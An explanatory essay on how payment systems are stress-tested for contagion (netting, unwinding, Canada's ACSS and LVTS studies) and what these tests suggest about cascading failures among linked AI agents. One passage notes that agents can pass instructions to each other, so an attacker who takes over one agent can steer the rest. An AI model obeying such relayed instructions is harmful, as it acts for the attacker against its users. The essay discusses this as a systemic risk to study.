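# Contagion stress tests of payment systems as a model for cascading failures among AI agents

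## Payment settlement and networks of AI agents: the basics

Central banks test payment systems for contagion. In the simplest version, economists take the payments that banks sent each other on some past day, suppose that one bank fails, and work out which other banks would then run short of money. They have run such simulations since 1986. The same test might show how the failure of one AI agent spreads to others. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. Companies have begun to chain agents together, so a mistake by one can become the starting point of the next. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes research on such risks as only beginning. The two problems look similar, but how similar they are depends on how money moves between banks and on what one agent takes from another.

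### How a payment between banks settles

*Settlement Risk in Large-Value Payments Systems* (Shen, 1997) gives the example of an insurance company that buys $20 million of government bonds from a securities firm. If both firms used the same bank, the bank would move the money from one account to the other. If they use different banks, the money has to move between those banks, so both banks hold accounts at another bank, usually the central bank. The insurer's bank sends an instruction, and the central bank debits that bank's account and credits the account of the securities firm's bank, which then credits its customer. The transfer between the two banks is the settlement. The institutions that send and receive payments directly in such a system are its participants.

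Payment systems have two basic designs. In real-time gross settlement (RTGS), the system settles each payment individually and with finality as the bank makes it, using money held at the central bank. Fedwire, which the US Federal Reserve runs, works this way. In deferred net settlement, the system passes on payment messages throughout the day but moves no money until the end of a period, usually the day. It then offsets each participant's payments to and from all the others, a process called multilateral netting, and the participant pays or receives only the balance. A participant that has sent more in payments than it has received has a net debit position.

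Shen shows the saving with three invented banks. On one day, Ash pays Birch $15 million and Cedar $10 million, Birch pays Ash $10 million, and Cedar pays Ash $20 million.

| Bank | Sends ($ million) | Receives ($ million) | Balance ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 25 | 30 | +5 |
| Birch | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| Cedar | 20 | 10 | −10 |

The four payments total $55 million. With netting, only $10 million moves. Cedar pays it in at the end of the day, and Ash and Birch get $5 million each. With gross settlement, the banks would need $55 million between them if each had to fund its payments from money it already held. That is the worst case, because banks can pay out money they have just received. If Cedar starts the day with $20 million and pays Ash first, Ash can use the money to pay Birch, Birch can pay Ash, and Ash can pay Cedar. The $20 million then covers all four payments, but it is twice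 what netting requires and is enough only if Cedar pays first.

The saving is also large in practice. CHIPS, a privately run system for dollar payments between large banks, settled $26 of payments for each dollar of funding in 2025, according to the Dallas Fed's *Discussion of 'An Efficient Liquidity Savings Mechanism'* (2026). Fedwire's figure was $4.55, an average from before 2021. The design does not explain all of the gap, since banks can choose to send CHIPS the payments that offset each other well. On an average day in 2025, Fedwire carried about $4.6 trillion and CHIPS about $2 trillion.

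Netting exposes banks to the risk that another bank will fail before settlement. A bank that learns in the morning of an incoming payment may let its customer spend the money at once, although the bank won't receive it until evening. In effect it has lent to the sending bank, often without thinking of it as a loan. *Daylight Overdrafts and Payments System Risks* (Mengle, 1985) describes this position on CHIPS, which then settled once a day. The sending bank could not cancel a payment, but for the receiver the payment remained provisional until the end-of-day settlement. If a sender failed before then, the other banks would not get money they had counted on.

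Gross settlement removes that exposure because each payment is final, meaning that the sender can no longer take it back on its own authority. *The role of time-critical liquidity in financial markets* (Marshall and Steigerwald, 2013) adds that the recipient can safely use the money for its own payments. This economic side of finality matters more for contagion. If a bank in an RTGS system fails at noon, the payments it made at eleven harm no one, though the payments it has not yet made still can. RTGS has replaced deferred net settlement for large payments in most of the world, and CHIPS now nets payments continuously and settles them finally during the day.

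### Short of cash, or insolvent

A bank is insolvent when its debts exceed its assets. A solvent bank can still be unable to make a payment when it falls due. Liquidity is money that a bank can pay out at once, and the amount it lacks is its liquidity shortfall. Shen gives the example of a snowstorm that cuts communications between a bank's branches, so that one branch cannot sell loans to raise the day's settlement money. A day's delay is more serious in a payment system than in most businesses because other banks may need that money within the hour.

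A shortage of cash can also turn into insolvency. *Using counterfactual simulations to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* (Upper, 2007) recounts a simulation in which all banks called in their loans to each other at the same time. Every bank was solvent at the start, but some lacked enough liquid assets to repay, and their defaults made some of their creditors insolvent.

Payment systems have several defences, and the stress tests represent each one as a number or a rule. The basic rule of an RTGS system, according to Marshall and Steigerwald, is that a payment settles if and only if the sender has enough money in its account, or enough credit available, at that moment. When a payment fails this condition, some systems reject it and others hold it in a queue until money comes in. Shen reports that in the Swiss system of the mid-1990s, at least 45% of payments had to wait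 on an average day. Delays also spread, because a bank whose incoming payments are stuck may be unable to send its own. If enough banks wait for each other, the system reaches gridlock.

Central banks reduce the danger by lending to participants during the day. In many countries they lend only against collateral, meaning assets that the borrower pledges in advance and the lender can sell if the borrower does not repay. Netting systems also use collateral, along with credit limits that cap how much a participant may owe. In Shen's example of a system with 101 participants, 50 are each willing to let a certain bank owe them up to $20 million, and another 50 up to $10 million, for a total of $1.5 billion. The system's rules set the bank's overall limit at 5% of that total, or $75 million. This figure is useful for testing the system because it is the largest shortfall the bank's failure can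 cause at settlement.

The failure of Herstatt, a small German bank that the authorities closed on the afternoon of 26 June 1974, made central banks worry about settlement. Its trading partners had already paid it German marks that day, and its correspondent bank in New York then withheld $620 million in dollar payments. In response, banks in New York held back payments to each other until they had received money themselves. *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt Bank* (Norman, 2015) traces how the delays spread from one financial centre to the next. According to *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (2026), the turmoil subsided only after major central banks signalled that they would supply enough liquidity.

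### The skeleton of a cascade test

The danger at issue has an official name and definition. CPMI's *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from the central banks' international committee on payments, defines systemic risk as the risk that some participants' inability "to perform as expected" will leave others unable to meet their obligations when due. Tests for it differ in their data and in the rules they apply, but they share a skeleton:

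1. Pick a participant and make it fail.
2. Recalculate what every other participant receives and owes.
3. Compare each survivor's loss with what it can bear.
4. Treat any survivor whose loss is too large as failed too, and go back to step 2. Stop when a round brings no new failure.

A failure that another participant's failure causes is a knock-on default. Upper writes the rule for loans between banks in a few symbols. Let *x*<sub>ji</sub> be the amount that bank *i* owes bank *j*, let *L* be the share of a debt that creditors lose when the debtor fails, and let *c*<sub>j</sub> be the capital with which bank *j* can absorb losses. If bank *i* fails, bank *j* fails as well when

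*L* · *x*<sub>ji</sub> > *c*<sub>j</sub>

and a further bank *k* fails in the next round when

*L* · (*x*<sub>ki</sub> + *x*<sub>kj</sub>) > *c*<sub>k</sub>.

The sum in brackets makes this a cascade, since bank *k* might survive either loss alone but fail from both. Researchers usually let each bank fail in turn and repeat the exercise for many values of *L*, because whether failures spread at all depends heavily on *L*.

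In a payment system, a bank's failure is often judged by its cash rather than its capital. Suppose each of Shen's three banks has $2 million in available funds, and Cedar owes $10 million at the end of the day and cannot pay. Suppose also that the system responds by unwinding, which means cancelling all payments to and from Cedar and recalculating the other banks' balances. Ash loses the $20 million it expected from Cedar and no longer has to pay Cedar $10 million, so instead of receiving $5 million it now owes $5 million. It has only $2 million, so it fails. Once the system cancels Ash's payments too, Birch has no payments left to make or receive, and the cascade ends. Birch had no dealings with Cedar that day, but it still lost the $15 million payment it expected from Ash.

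If Ash had held $5 million, the trouble would have ended with Cedar. The result of a stress test depends on how much each bank owes each other bank, how much loss each can bear, and how the rules treat a failed bank's payments. A mistake about any of these can reverse the result. In a study of German banks that Upper reviews, banks with 76% of the banking system's assets failed in the worst case when the test counted debts in full, but banks with less than 10% failed when it first offset what each pair of banks owed each other. A similar study of Austrian banks found that offsetting made little difference.

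Upper also notes that the banks in these simulations do almost nothing while the losses come in. Upper therefore considers the tests better at showing whether contagion could be a problem, and perhaps which banks are critical, than at predicting the course of a crisis. In the Herstatt case, much of the disruption came from banks that had not failed and were protecting themselves, but none of the four steps has a surviving bank change its behaviour.

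### What AI agents depend on

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model working in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result, and repeats. Software around the model turns its text into actions, such as a database query or an email, and feeds the results back as new text. A program that answers a single prompt and stops is not an agent by this definition.

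Two agents are linked when the behaviour of one can depend on the other, through a message, a direct call from one program to another, or a file that both can edit. A dependency network maps which agents use which other agents' outputs as inputs. *Recursive Governance* (2026) formalises this by representing each agent as a point and drawing an arrow from agent A to agent B if B uses A's output or calls A as a tool. If A fails, every agent reachable by following the arrows from A may be working on corrupted data.

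An IT help desk is an everyday example. Reid and colleagues list help-desk agents, such as those of the company Moveworks, among the systems already in use. These agents classify employees' requests, route them to the right team, and settle common ones, such as password resets, without human help. One agent might sort the requests while another carries out the repairs. Suppose an employee writes that the payroll system will not open. The sorting agent labels this a forgotten password, and the repair agent resets the password and closes the request. If the real cause was a missing permission, the repair agent has responded correctly to an incorrect label. An agent that compiles the weekly list of IT problems will then count one more forgotten password.

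The comparison with banks is already imperfect here. A wrong label looks like any other label, so it is harder to notice than a missing payment, which leaves a visible gap in an account. There is also no obvious equivalent of Ash's $2 million for agents, meaning the amount of error that an agent can take before it fails too. *Recursive Governance* scores the risk to an agent by adding a penalty of 15 for failure upstream and 5 for a blocked agent upstream, but these are settings in a formula, whereas a debt between banks is an amount that can be looked up. Its map also cannot contain loops, which are common in payment networks, as when Ash pays Birch and Birch pays Ash.

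Reid and colleagues describe how common such chains were in mid-2026, based on answers from a selection of firms that included online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups. Some customer-service systems had a router agent that passed each query to a specialist agent, and coding agents started worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Otherwise, firms rarely connected their agents deliberately. The hand-offs were also fairly safe, because the router usually passed on the customer's original query in full, which gave the specialist a chance to notice a mistake. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes faster change, with agents increasingly reading each other's output, calling each other as tools and sharing workspaces.

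The two accounts can be reconciled, since agents can become linked without anyone planning it. Reid and colleagues note that the assistants of different employees may meet in the same documents, calendars and code. These unplanned links make a cascade test harder, because a firm may have no record of them, whereas a central bank can map a payment system from its payment records.

Unlike payments, messages between agents can also carry instructions. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* points out that any agent able to put text in front of another is a possible source of instructions to it, so an attacker who takes over one agent gains a way to persuade the rest. The paper treats this separately from a second effect, in which each agent becomes more active because the others are. The second effect has a closer parallel in banking, where delays by some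 banks after Herstatt led to more delays by others.

Agents that run on the same model can fail together even if they are not directly connected. This is a common-cause failure, in which several agents fail at once because they share a component, a supplier or a way of reacting. Payment systems have the same weakness, and the CPMI glossary lists reliance on a common service provider as a form of interdependency. Among agents the overlap can be complete, since a firm can run any number of copies of one design, and Reid and colleagues warn that a single flaw then appears identically in all of them. At the help desk, passing on the employee's original message protects against a sorting error only if the repair agent reads the message differently from the sorting agent. If both run on one model that misreads complaints about the payroll system, the repair agent is likely to agree with the wrong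 label.

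## Cancelling a failed bank's payments: tests on net settlement systems

In the three-bank example, Ash failed because the system unwound Cedar's payments. CHIPS had such a rule in the 1980s. *Legal and Regulatory Reform in Electronic Payments* (Mengle 1988) explains that under Rule 13, CHIPS would unwind the payments of any bank that could not settle, then try to settle without that bank. CHIPS carried just under $622 billion a day at the time. No participant had yet failed to settle, so the rule had never been used.

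*Payments Finality and Risk of Settlement Failure* (Humphrey, 1986) was the first study to use real payment data to measure contagion through a payment system. It simulated cancelling a failed bank's payments, and more than a third of the institutions failed. Researchers in Italy, Finland and Canada later adapted the method, and in most of their simulations hardly any institutions failed.

### Humphrey's test on four banks

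*Estimating Settlement Risk and the Potential for Contagion* (Northcott, 2002) describes Humphrey's procedure, which follows the four steps of the basic cascade test. Each round cancels the payments of the banks that have just failed. A surviving bank then fails if its balance has worsened by at least the amount of its capital and it is now in a net debit position. The second condition is needed because a bank whose balance has worsened that much may still be due to receive money that evening, so it has nothing to pay and cannot default.

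In symbols, let *p*<sub>ij</sub> be the payments from bank *i* to bank *j*. The balance of bank *j* is

*b*<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> (*p*<sub>ij</sub> − *p*<sub>ji</sub>)

where the sum runs over the banks still in the system. If *j* started with a balance of *b*<sub>j</sub><sup>0</sup> and has capital *c*<sub>j</sub>, it fails when

*b*<sub>j</sub><sup>0</sup> − *b*<sub>j</sub> ≥ *c*<sub>j</sub> and *b*<sub>j</sub> < 0.

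Take four invented banks that make these payments in a day, in millions of dollars:

| | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from A | – | 100 | 20 | – |
| from B | 40 | – | 70 | – |
| from C | 10 | – | – | 60 |
| from D | 50 | 10 | – | – |

A sends 120 and receives 100, so it owes the system 20. B and D come out even, and C should receive 20. Suppose that A cannot pay, that B has capital of 50, and that C has capital of 30. The balances then develop as follows:

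| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | −20 | 0 | +20 | 0 |
| Without A | – | −60 | +10 | +50 |
| Without A and B | – | – | −60 | +60 |
| Without A, B and C | – | – | – | 0 |

When the system removes A's payments, B loses the 100 it expected from A and no longer has to pay A 40. B's balance falls by 60, more than its capital, and it is in debit, so it fails. C survives this round with a balance of +10. Removing B's payments costs C the 70 it expected from B. C's balance is now −60, which is 80 lower than at the start, and it fails too. D has no payments left to make or receive, and survives.

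If B had held capital of 70, it would have survived its loss of 60 and the cascade would have ended in the first round. C and D would then have been safe without any change in their own capital.

A owed only 20, but its failure brought down two banks with combined capital of 80. Unwinding A's payments caused most of that damage. Each survivor loses what A should have paid it and keeps what it should have paid A, which changes B's balance by −60, C's by −10 and D's by +50. These changes add up to −20, the amount A could not pay, but because D gains 50, B and C together lose 70. If the system had left the payments in place and split the missing 20 among the survivors, no bank could have lost more than 20, which both B and C could have absorbed.

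A firm has a similar choice if it discovers in the evening that one of its AI agents has been making errors all day. It can discard everything the agent produced, including correct work that other agents have already used, or it can look for the errors and repair only those.

### From 37.3% to 0.3%

Humphrey ran three simulations with two days of data. In the first, which Northcott considers indicative of the rest, the failure of a large participant causes 37.3% of the institutions to fail. Northcott takes this as a sign that contagion could be serious but warns against generalising from so small a sample. Humphrey also gave no particular reason for using capital as the threshold, and the simulation left out any money that survivors might recover from their customers or from the failed bank. In a discussion of CHIPS, Mengle describes the simulation as a "worse case" scenario.

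Angelini, Maresca and Russo (1996), in *Systemic risk in the netting system*, ran a much larger test on Italy's netting system. They simulated the failure of every participant in turn on each of 21 business days. They ran the test once with capital as the threshold and once with liquid assets, which they measured as the securities a bank could borrow against at the central bank. A surviving bank failed if its balance worsened by more than the threshold.

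According to Northcott, only 0.3% of the remaining Italian participants failed after a major one defaulted. On an average day, 4% of participants could bring down at least one other bank, and over the 21 days 20% could do so at least once. The banks that failed as a result were also a small group. An average over all banks and days hides this concentration, as would a test of a few banks chosen at random, so a supervisor would learn more from a list of the banks that can start a cascade.

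Kuussaari (1996) used different thresholds for Finland. The study counted a bank as insolvent if its balance worsened by more than half of its own funds, and as out of cash if its new net debit position exceeded its overdraft limit at the Bank of Finland. The overdraft limit is a better measure of ability to pay than capital, because a bank can draw on it the same evening. Kuussaari found that one bank's failure could cause serious problems for others but that long series of failures were unlikely. Northcott puts the contagion at about the same level as in Italy.

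The choice of threshold probably does not explain the gap between Humphrey's result and the Italian one. Both studies compared the change in a bank's balance with its capital, and Humphrey also required the bank to be in debit, which can only reduce the number of failures. The number of simulations matters more, because Humphrey's two days may have been unusual. So does the size of the payments. The test compares one day's payments with capital built up over years, so a bank is at risk only if it expects a very large amount from one other bank that day. CHIPS handled wholesale payments that averaged $4.6 million each in 1988, and exposures from payments that large can grow quickly.

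### Customers, creditors and the central bank

Northcott's study covers the Automated Clearing Settlement System (ACSS), through which Canadian banks settle cheques, debit card purchases and other mostly small payments. Twelve institutions, including the Bank of Canada, took part directly. For each of 231 days between August 2000 and June 2001, Northcott simulated the failure of each institution with a net debit position. This gave 1,200 trials, which Northcott repeated under many assumptions.

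The assumptions concern what happens after the failure, which Humphrey largely left out. Northcott's *Systemic Risk, Designation, and the ACSS* gives the example of a tenant who pays rent with a cheque drawn on Bank A. The landlord deposits it at Bank B, which credits the landlord's account at once, as banks on CHIPS often did. This is provisional credit, meaning that the bank may take the money back if the payment is not completed. If Bank A fails and returns the cheque, Bank B's loss depends on whether the money is still in the landlord's account and whether Bank B is willing to take it back.

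Unwinding in the ACSS was also more one-sided than on CHIPS. The failed bank returned the items on which it owed money and kept those on which other banks owed it money, so a survivor's balance could worsen but never improve. In the four-bank example, D would not have gained 50. If A had returned everything it could, B would have lost the full 100 and C 20, while A would have gone from owing 20 to being owed 100 by the other banks.

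If the failed bank returned only some items, it might still owe money afterwards. Only the survivors to which the failed bank still owed money on balance had to cover this shortfall, in proportion to the amounts they were owed.

Finally, survivors are creditors of the failed bank and can expect to recover some of their money from its estate. Northcott assumes a recovery of 75% in present value, based on the experience of Canada's deposit insurer since 1983. The insurer recovered only 12% in present value from the Canadian Commercial Bank and 34% from the Northland Bank, which both failed in 1985. Northcott considers these cases a poor guide because Canada changed its banking supervision substantially afterwards.

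These elements combine into one formula for a survivor's loss:

loss = (*share of shortfall* + *φ* · *α* · *S*) · (1 − *R*)

Here *S* is the value of the payments the survivor expected from the failed bank, *α* is the proportion of them that the failed bank returns, *φ* is the proportion of the returned value that the survivor cannot get back from its customers, and *R* is the proportion of the remaining loss that the survivor recovers from the failed bank's estate.

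The survivor also has to find cash on the day itself, and it may need much more than it eventually loses. Northcott therefore uses three thresholds. Under the credit threshold, a bank fails if its loss is at least as large as its usable capital. Under the liquidity threshold, it fails if the amount it has to pay that day is at least as large as its available liquid assets. Under the joint threshold, it fails only if both are true.

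The joint threshold assumes that whenever a bank runs short of cash, the Bank of Canada correctly judges whether it is solvent. A solvent bank that is short of cash can borrow from the central bank against collateral, so it still settles. An insolvent bank with enough cash can also settle that day, perhaps before anyone has noticed that it is insolvent. A bank therefore defaults only if it is short of both cash and capital. Northcott regards this as the most realistic threshold for Canada but concedes that a central bank may misjudge which banks are solvent.

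This choice can make a large difference. Suppose bank B has capital of 50 and liquid assets of 80, of which 40 are available at short notice. Bank A fails and returns half of the payments it owed, which lowers B's balance by 50, and B has to pay in that amount the same evening. B recovers half of the 50 from its customers and three quarters of the rest from A's estate, so its final loss is 6.25.

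| Threshold | Comparison | Does B fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Humphrey's | balance worsens by 50; capital is 50 | yes |
| Liquidity | must pay 50; has 40 available | yes |
| Credit | loses 6.25; capital is 50 | no |
| Joint | short of cash but solvent | no |

The payments and the bank are the same in every row. A test that counted B as failed would then cancel B's payments, which might cause C to fail. Under the joint threshold, B would not count as failed, so the test would end with no contagion found.

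### Normal and extreme conditions

Northcott built two sets of assumptions and then varied them one at a time.

| Assumption | Normal | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capital that a survivor can use | 100% | 10% |
| Liquid assets that a survivor can use | 50% | 10% |
| Payments that the failed bank returns | 50% | 100% |
| Returned value that survivors get back from customers | 50% | 0% |
| Recovery from the failed bank's estate | 75% | 75% |

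Under normal conditions with the joint threshold, none of the 1,200 defaults caused another. This remained true when Northcott replaced one assumption at a time with a much worse one, such as no recovery from the failed bank's estate.

The joint threshold accounts for only some of this result. With a fifth of their liquid assets available and everything else normal, the banks survived every trial even under the liquidity threshold alone. Failures began when the available share fell to 15%. At 5%, the liquidity threshold gave an average of 0.27 knock-on defaults per trial, and in the worst trial all ten other commercial participants failed. The joint threshold still gave no knock-on defaults, because all of these banks were solvent and the model assumes that the central bank would lend to them. If the central bank hesitated, or if the banks had already pledged their assets elsewhere, the result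 under the liquidity threshold alone would be the relevant one.

Extreme conditions produced little contagion under the joint threshold. The 1,200 trials led to 184 knock-on defaults, with no more than two in any one trial and none in 86% of trials. When Northcott also set recovery from the estate to zero, 84% of trials still had none, but in two trials every participant except the central bank failed. Those two trials assume that banks have a tenth of their normal capital and cash, customers return nothing and the estate pays nothing. Northcott considers this combination extraordinarily unlikely, but the assumptions are not independent, since capital, cash and recovery rates could all fall together in a banking crisis.

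Reducing every payment by a quarter cut the largest cascade from ten banks to two. If other systems are as sensitive to payment size, a moderate difference in the size of payments relative to capital could explain much of the gap between the results for CHIPS and Italy.

As in Italy, a few banks caused most of the contagion. Under extreme conditions, only six of the eleven commercial participants could bring down another, and three of them caused 68% of the failures. Two banks accounted for 99% of the knock-on defaults. The most dangerous participant stood out because it dealt unusually heavily with particular banks, so its failure caused them large losses instead of spreading a small loss across all participants. It did not always have the largest debt, and it was not one of the largest participants, so a supervisor who tested only the largest banks could have missed it.

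Most cascades were short. In the worst-case scenario, 89% of the knock-on defaults came in the first round, from banks that had dealt directly with the first failed bank. Northcott connects this with a theoretical model by Allen and Gale (2000), in which a shock does less harm when every bank is linked to every other, because each bears a small part of the loss. When each bank is linked to only a few neighbours, the loss stays concentrated and can spread from one to the next. The Canadian participants all dealt with each other daily, though not in equal amounts.

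Northcott's most practical finding was that, under extreme conditions, the number of knock-on defaults rose with the proportion of payments that the failed bank returned. Across 1,200 trials, there were no such defaults when it returned nothing, about 16 when it returned half, about 78 when it returned three quarters, and 184 when it returned everything. Unwinding these payments was supposed to protect the system by reducing what the failed bank owed. It did reduce that debt, but the surviving banks had already credited the returned payments to their customers, so unwinding helped only if they could get most of that money back. When Northcott assumed that customers returned everything, there was no contagion.

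The failed bank also largely controlled the proportion returned, since the rules required it to return the items still in its possession. It would therefore have decided how much damage its own failure did, even though the rule was meant to contain that failure.

### Canada stops unwinding

Northcott's results contributed to the Bank of Canada's decision not to designate the ACSS for formal oversight as a source of systemic risk. The decision also reflected a change in how Canadian banks paid each other. Until 1999 the ACSS carried both large and small payments. Many of the large ones then moved to a new system with stronger protections, and a C$25 million cap on single payments in the ACSS was due to take effect in 2003.

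Canada abolished unwinding in the ACSS in August 2012. *Removal of the Unwinding Provisions in the Automated Clearing Settlement System* (Labelle and Taylor, 2014) lists the reasons. Electronic payments had largely replaced paper, and computer systems could not always reverse them. Customers had faster access to incoming money, so banks were less likely to get it back. A receiver who took over a failed bank would have had no legal duty to follow the system's rules. If the failed bank returned more than it owed, as A could in the example above, the survivors might have had to go to court to recover the surplus.

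Under the new rule, the payments stand and the survivors cover the shortfall. Each pays in proportion to the payments that it was expecting from the failed bank:

*contribution* = *shortfall* × (*payments due to this survivor* ÷ *payments due to all survivors*)

In the four-bank example, A owes 20 and was due to pay 100 to B and 20 to C. B therefore contributes about 16.7, C about 3.3, and D nothing. B's capital of 50 covers its contribution, but could not cover the 60 it lost when the system removed A's payments. The rule change therefore ends the cascade without any bank holding more capital.

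Labelle and Taylor applied the new rule to every net debit position between 2007 and 2013, a total of 9,026 simulated defaults. The average contribution from a surviving bank was C$14.7 million, and the largest was C$473.6 million. Almost 98% of contributions were less than 1% of the survivor's Tier 1 capital, the regulators' core measure of a bank's own funds, and the highest share was 15.8%. When two banks failed on the same day, the highest share rose to 23%. No survivor came close to losing all its capital, so there was no second round of defaults.

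They then calculated how much larger each shortfall would have to be before some survivor's contribution reached 25% of its capital. On average the shortfall would have to grow 813 times, but that figure is not very informative because many of the shortfalls were tiny and could grow enormously without hurting anyone. The worst cases are a better guide to the system's safety margin. Twenty of the 9,026 shortfalls would have had to increase by less than 200%, and the tightest case by 58%. That is still a wide margin, since a bank that loses a quarter of its capital may well survive.

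In *A Primer on Credit Risk in Payments Canada's Automated Clearing Settlement System*, Arjani (2016) repeated the exercise for 2005 to 2015 and reached a less reassuring conclusion, although the results were similar. Across 14,202 simulated defaults, the largest shortfall was C$2.06 billion. The largest contribution by a single surviving bank was C$511 million, from a shortfall of only C$1.17 billion. On some days, a bank owed half or more of its payments to one other bank, so a medium-sized shortfall could fall mainly on one survivor while a larger one was spread more evenly.

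The two studies differ mainly in how they report these amounts. Labelle and Taylor divided each contribution by the survivor's capital, its liquid assets and its collateral in the large-value payment system. Arjani left the amounts in dollars and pointed out that survivors would have to pay them at short notice, probably during a crisis. A sum that looks manageable in normal times might then be hard to raise. The Canadian financial system had never experienced a failure like the simulated one. The payment records came from days on which every bank expected the others to pay, and banks that suspected trouble might have held payments back.

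In May 2016 the Bank of Canada designated the ACSS as a prominent payment system, a new category for systems whose failure could harm the economy without threatening the financial system as a whole. The new standards required enough collateral or similar resources to cover the default of the participant with the largest exposure in extreme but plausible conditions. Participants began to pledge collateral on 12 March 2018 (The Paypers, *Payments Canada implements a new credit risk model for retail payments*, 2018). A failing bank's own assets would then meet at least part of the shortfall before the survivors had to contribute.

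## Collateral and shared losses: default tests on Canada's Large Value Transfer System

Northcott's cascades began when a failed bank returned payments that other banks had already credited to their customers. Canada's Large Value Transfer System (LVTS) ruled this out from its start in February 1999 by making each payment final as soon as it passed a set of automatic checks. But the LVTS was still a netting system, so a bank could fail while it owed money to the others. The banks pledged collateral at the start of each day to cover such a debt.

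### Credit limits between banks

Banks could send payments through two streams. In Tranche 1, a bank pledged enough collateral to cover its largest permitted net debit position. If it failed, that collateral paid its debt and no other bank lost anything. In Tranche 2, a bank could owe more than it had pledged, and the other banks covered the difference if it failed. Tranche 2 required much less collateral. McVanel (2005) reports in *The Impact of Unanticipated Defaults in Canada’s Large Value Transfer System* that it carried about 88% of the value.

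Each bank in Tranche 2 set a bilateral credit limit on how much each other bank could owe it, and could refuse credit altogether. A sender's net debt to any one bank could not exceed the limit that bank had granted, and its net debt to all banks combined could not exceed 24% of the sum of the limits granted to it. The percentage could be this low because incoming payments offset much of what a bank sent. The system rejected any payment that would break either limit or, if the payment was very large, held it in a queue.

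A bank that granted credit also had to back it. It pledged collateral worth 24% of the largest limit it had granted to any single bank. Let *b*<sub>ij</sub> be the limit that bank *i* grants to bank *j*, and let *θ* be the percentage. Bank *i*'s debt in Tranche 2 could rise to

*θ* · Σ<sub>j</sub> *b*<sub>ji</sub>

and its collateral for Tranche 2 was

*θ* · max<sub>j</sub> *b*<sub>ij</sub>.

The amount a bank could owe depended on the credit it received from other banks, while the collateral it had to pledge depended on the credit it granted them. A bank that received credit from many others could therefore owe far more than it had pledged.

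### One default, step by step

Suppose four banks, P, Q, R and S, have granted bank X limits of C$400 million, C$300 million, C$200 million and C$100 million. The limits add up to C$1 billion, so X can owe up to C$240 million in Tranche 2. The largest limit X has granted is C$400 million, so it has pledged C$96 million for Tranche 2, and another C$50 million for Tranche 1. A regulator closes X in the early afternoon, when X owes C$30 million in Tranche 1 and C$216 million in Tranche 2.

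The shortfall is the failed bank's net debit positions in both streams minus the collateral required for both:

*shortfall* = (*D*<sub>1</sub> + *D*<sub>2</sub>) − (*C*<sub>1</sub> + *C*<sub>2</sub>)

For X this gives (30 + 216) − (50 + 96) = C$100 million. The money to settle X's debt comes from three sources in a fixed order:

1. The Bank of Canada lends X the C$146 million that its collateral is worth and takes the collateral in exchange.
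2. The surviving banks cover the remaining C$100 million, in proportion to the credit limits they granted to X.
3. If the survivors' pledged collateral is not enough, the Bank of Canada supplies the rest.

| Bank | Limit granted to X (C$ million) | Contribution (C$ million) | Collateral pledged, if X's limit is its largest (C$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 400 | 40 | 96 |
| Q | 300 | 30 | 72 |
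| R | 200 | 20 | 48 |
| S | 100 | 10 | 24 |

The payments X sent before its closure are not reversed, so the survivors lose C$100 million in total. In the earlier four-bank example, where payments were unwound, the survivors could lose several times what the failed bank owed.

The third step is never needed when only one bank fails, as *Unanticipated Defaults and Losses in Canada's Large-Value Payments System, Revisited* (Ball and Engert, 2007) explains. X's shortfall cannot exceed 24% of the total limits it received, and the survivors split it in proportion to the limits they granted X. Each survivor therefore pays at most 24% of its own limit for X, and it has pledged at least that much. Even if X had used all its available credit, P would have paid only C$57.6 million of the C$96 million it had pledged.

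This guarantee no longer holds if two banks fail on the same day. Suppose bank Y, which had granted X no credit, also fails, and Q's share of Y's shortfall is C$50 million. Q's shares of the two shortfalls now total C$80 million, but it is liable only for the C$72 million it pledged. The Bank of Canada lends the remaining C$8 million.

The example leaves out the Bank of Canada, which also granted credit and shared in losses. It gave each bank a limit equal to 5% of the combined limits that bank received from the others, so it bore just under 5% of any shortfall even when only one bank failed.

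The Canadian Payments Association's *By-law No. 7 Respecting the Large Value Transfer System* (2001) legally required surviving banks to contribute. Each survivor's contribution depended on the largest limit it had granted the defaulter that day, so a bank that cut its limit at noon after hearing a rumour still paid according to the higher morning limit. Cutting the limit did stop the suspect bank from running up more debt.

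These rules set in advance the most that each bank can lose. A firm could limit an AI agent similarly, for instance by capping the refunds it may approve before a person reviews them. This works only for errors whose damage can be measured in money, which excludes the wrong label at the help desk.

### Two studies of single defaults

The rules ensured that the system could settle after one default, but each bank had to judge for itself whether it could afford its contribution. McVanel tested whether banks could, using 170 business days from March to October 2004, when the LVTS carried an average of C$130.2 billion a day. For each day, the study assumed that a regulator closed each of 13 banks in turn, when that bank owed the system most. This produced 2,167 defaults, and in 1,026 of them the bank's debt exceeded its collateral.

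The survivors' contributions averaged 0.35% of their Tier 1 capital. The worst contribution took about a third of a bank's capital but left the bank above the minimum its supervisor required. No survivor failed, so there was no second round of failures. Large banks paid more in dollars, but small banks paid about three times as much relative to their capital.

Several assumptions made these losses larger than a real default would probably cause. A regulator would try to close a bank after business hours, and the surviving banks would later recover some money from the failed bank's estate. The study also counted only the required collateral, but banks had pledged about three times as much on average. When McVanel counted all of it, the average shortfall fell from C$210.4 million to C$20.4 million. A bank close to failure might already have used its spare collateral elsewhere, so the larger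 figure is the safer estimate.

Losses could be larger or smaller if the default did not come as a surprise. On average, the shortfalls reached only 18% of what the credit limits allowed, but a failing bank might use nearly all its credit before it closed if customers saw trouble coming and moved their money out. McVanel expects that other banks would cut their limits in time, making losses smaller, but leaves the question to further research. The cuts would also prevent the suspect bank from making payments, which might hasten its failure. The data were not enough to settle the question because no bank had ever defaulted in the LVTS, as McVanel notes in a 2006 summary of the study.

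Ball and Engert repeated the test on 522 days between April 2004 and April 2006. The 7,034 defaults they simulated produced almost the same results. A survivor's contribution averaged 0.4% of its capital, and the largest was 34.3%.

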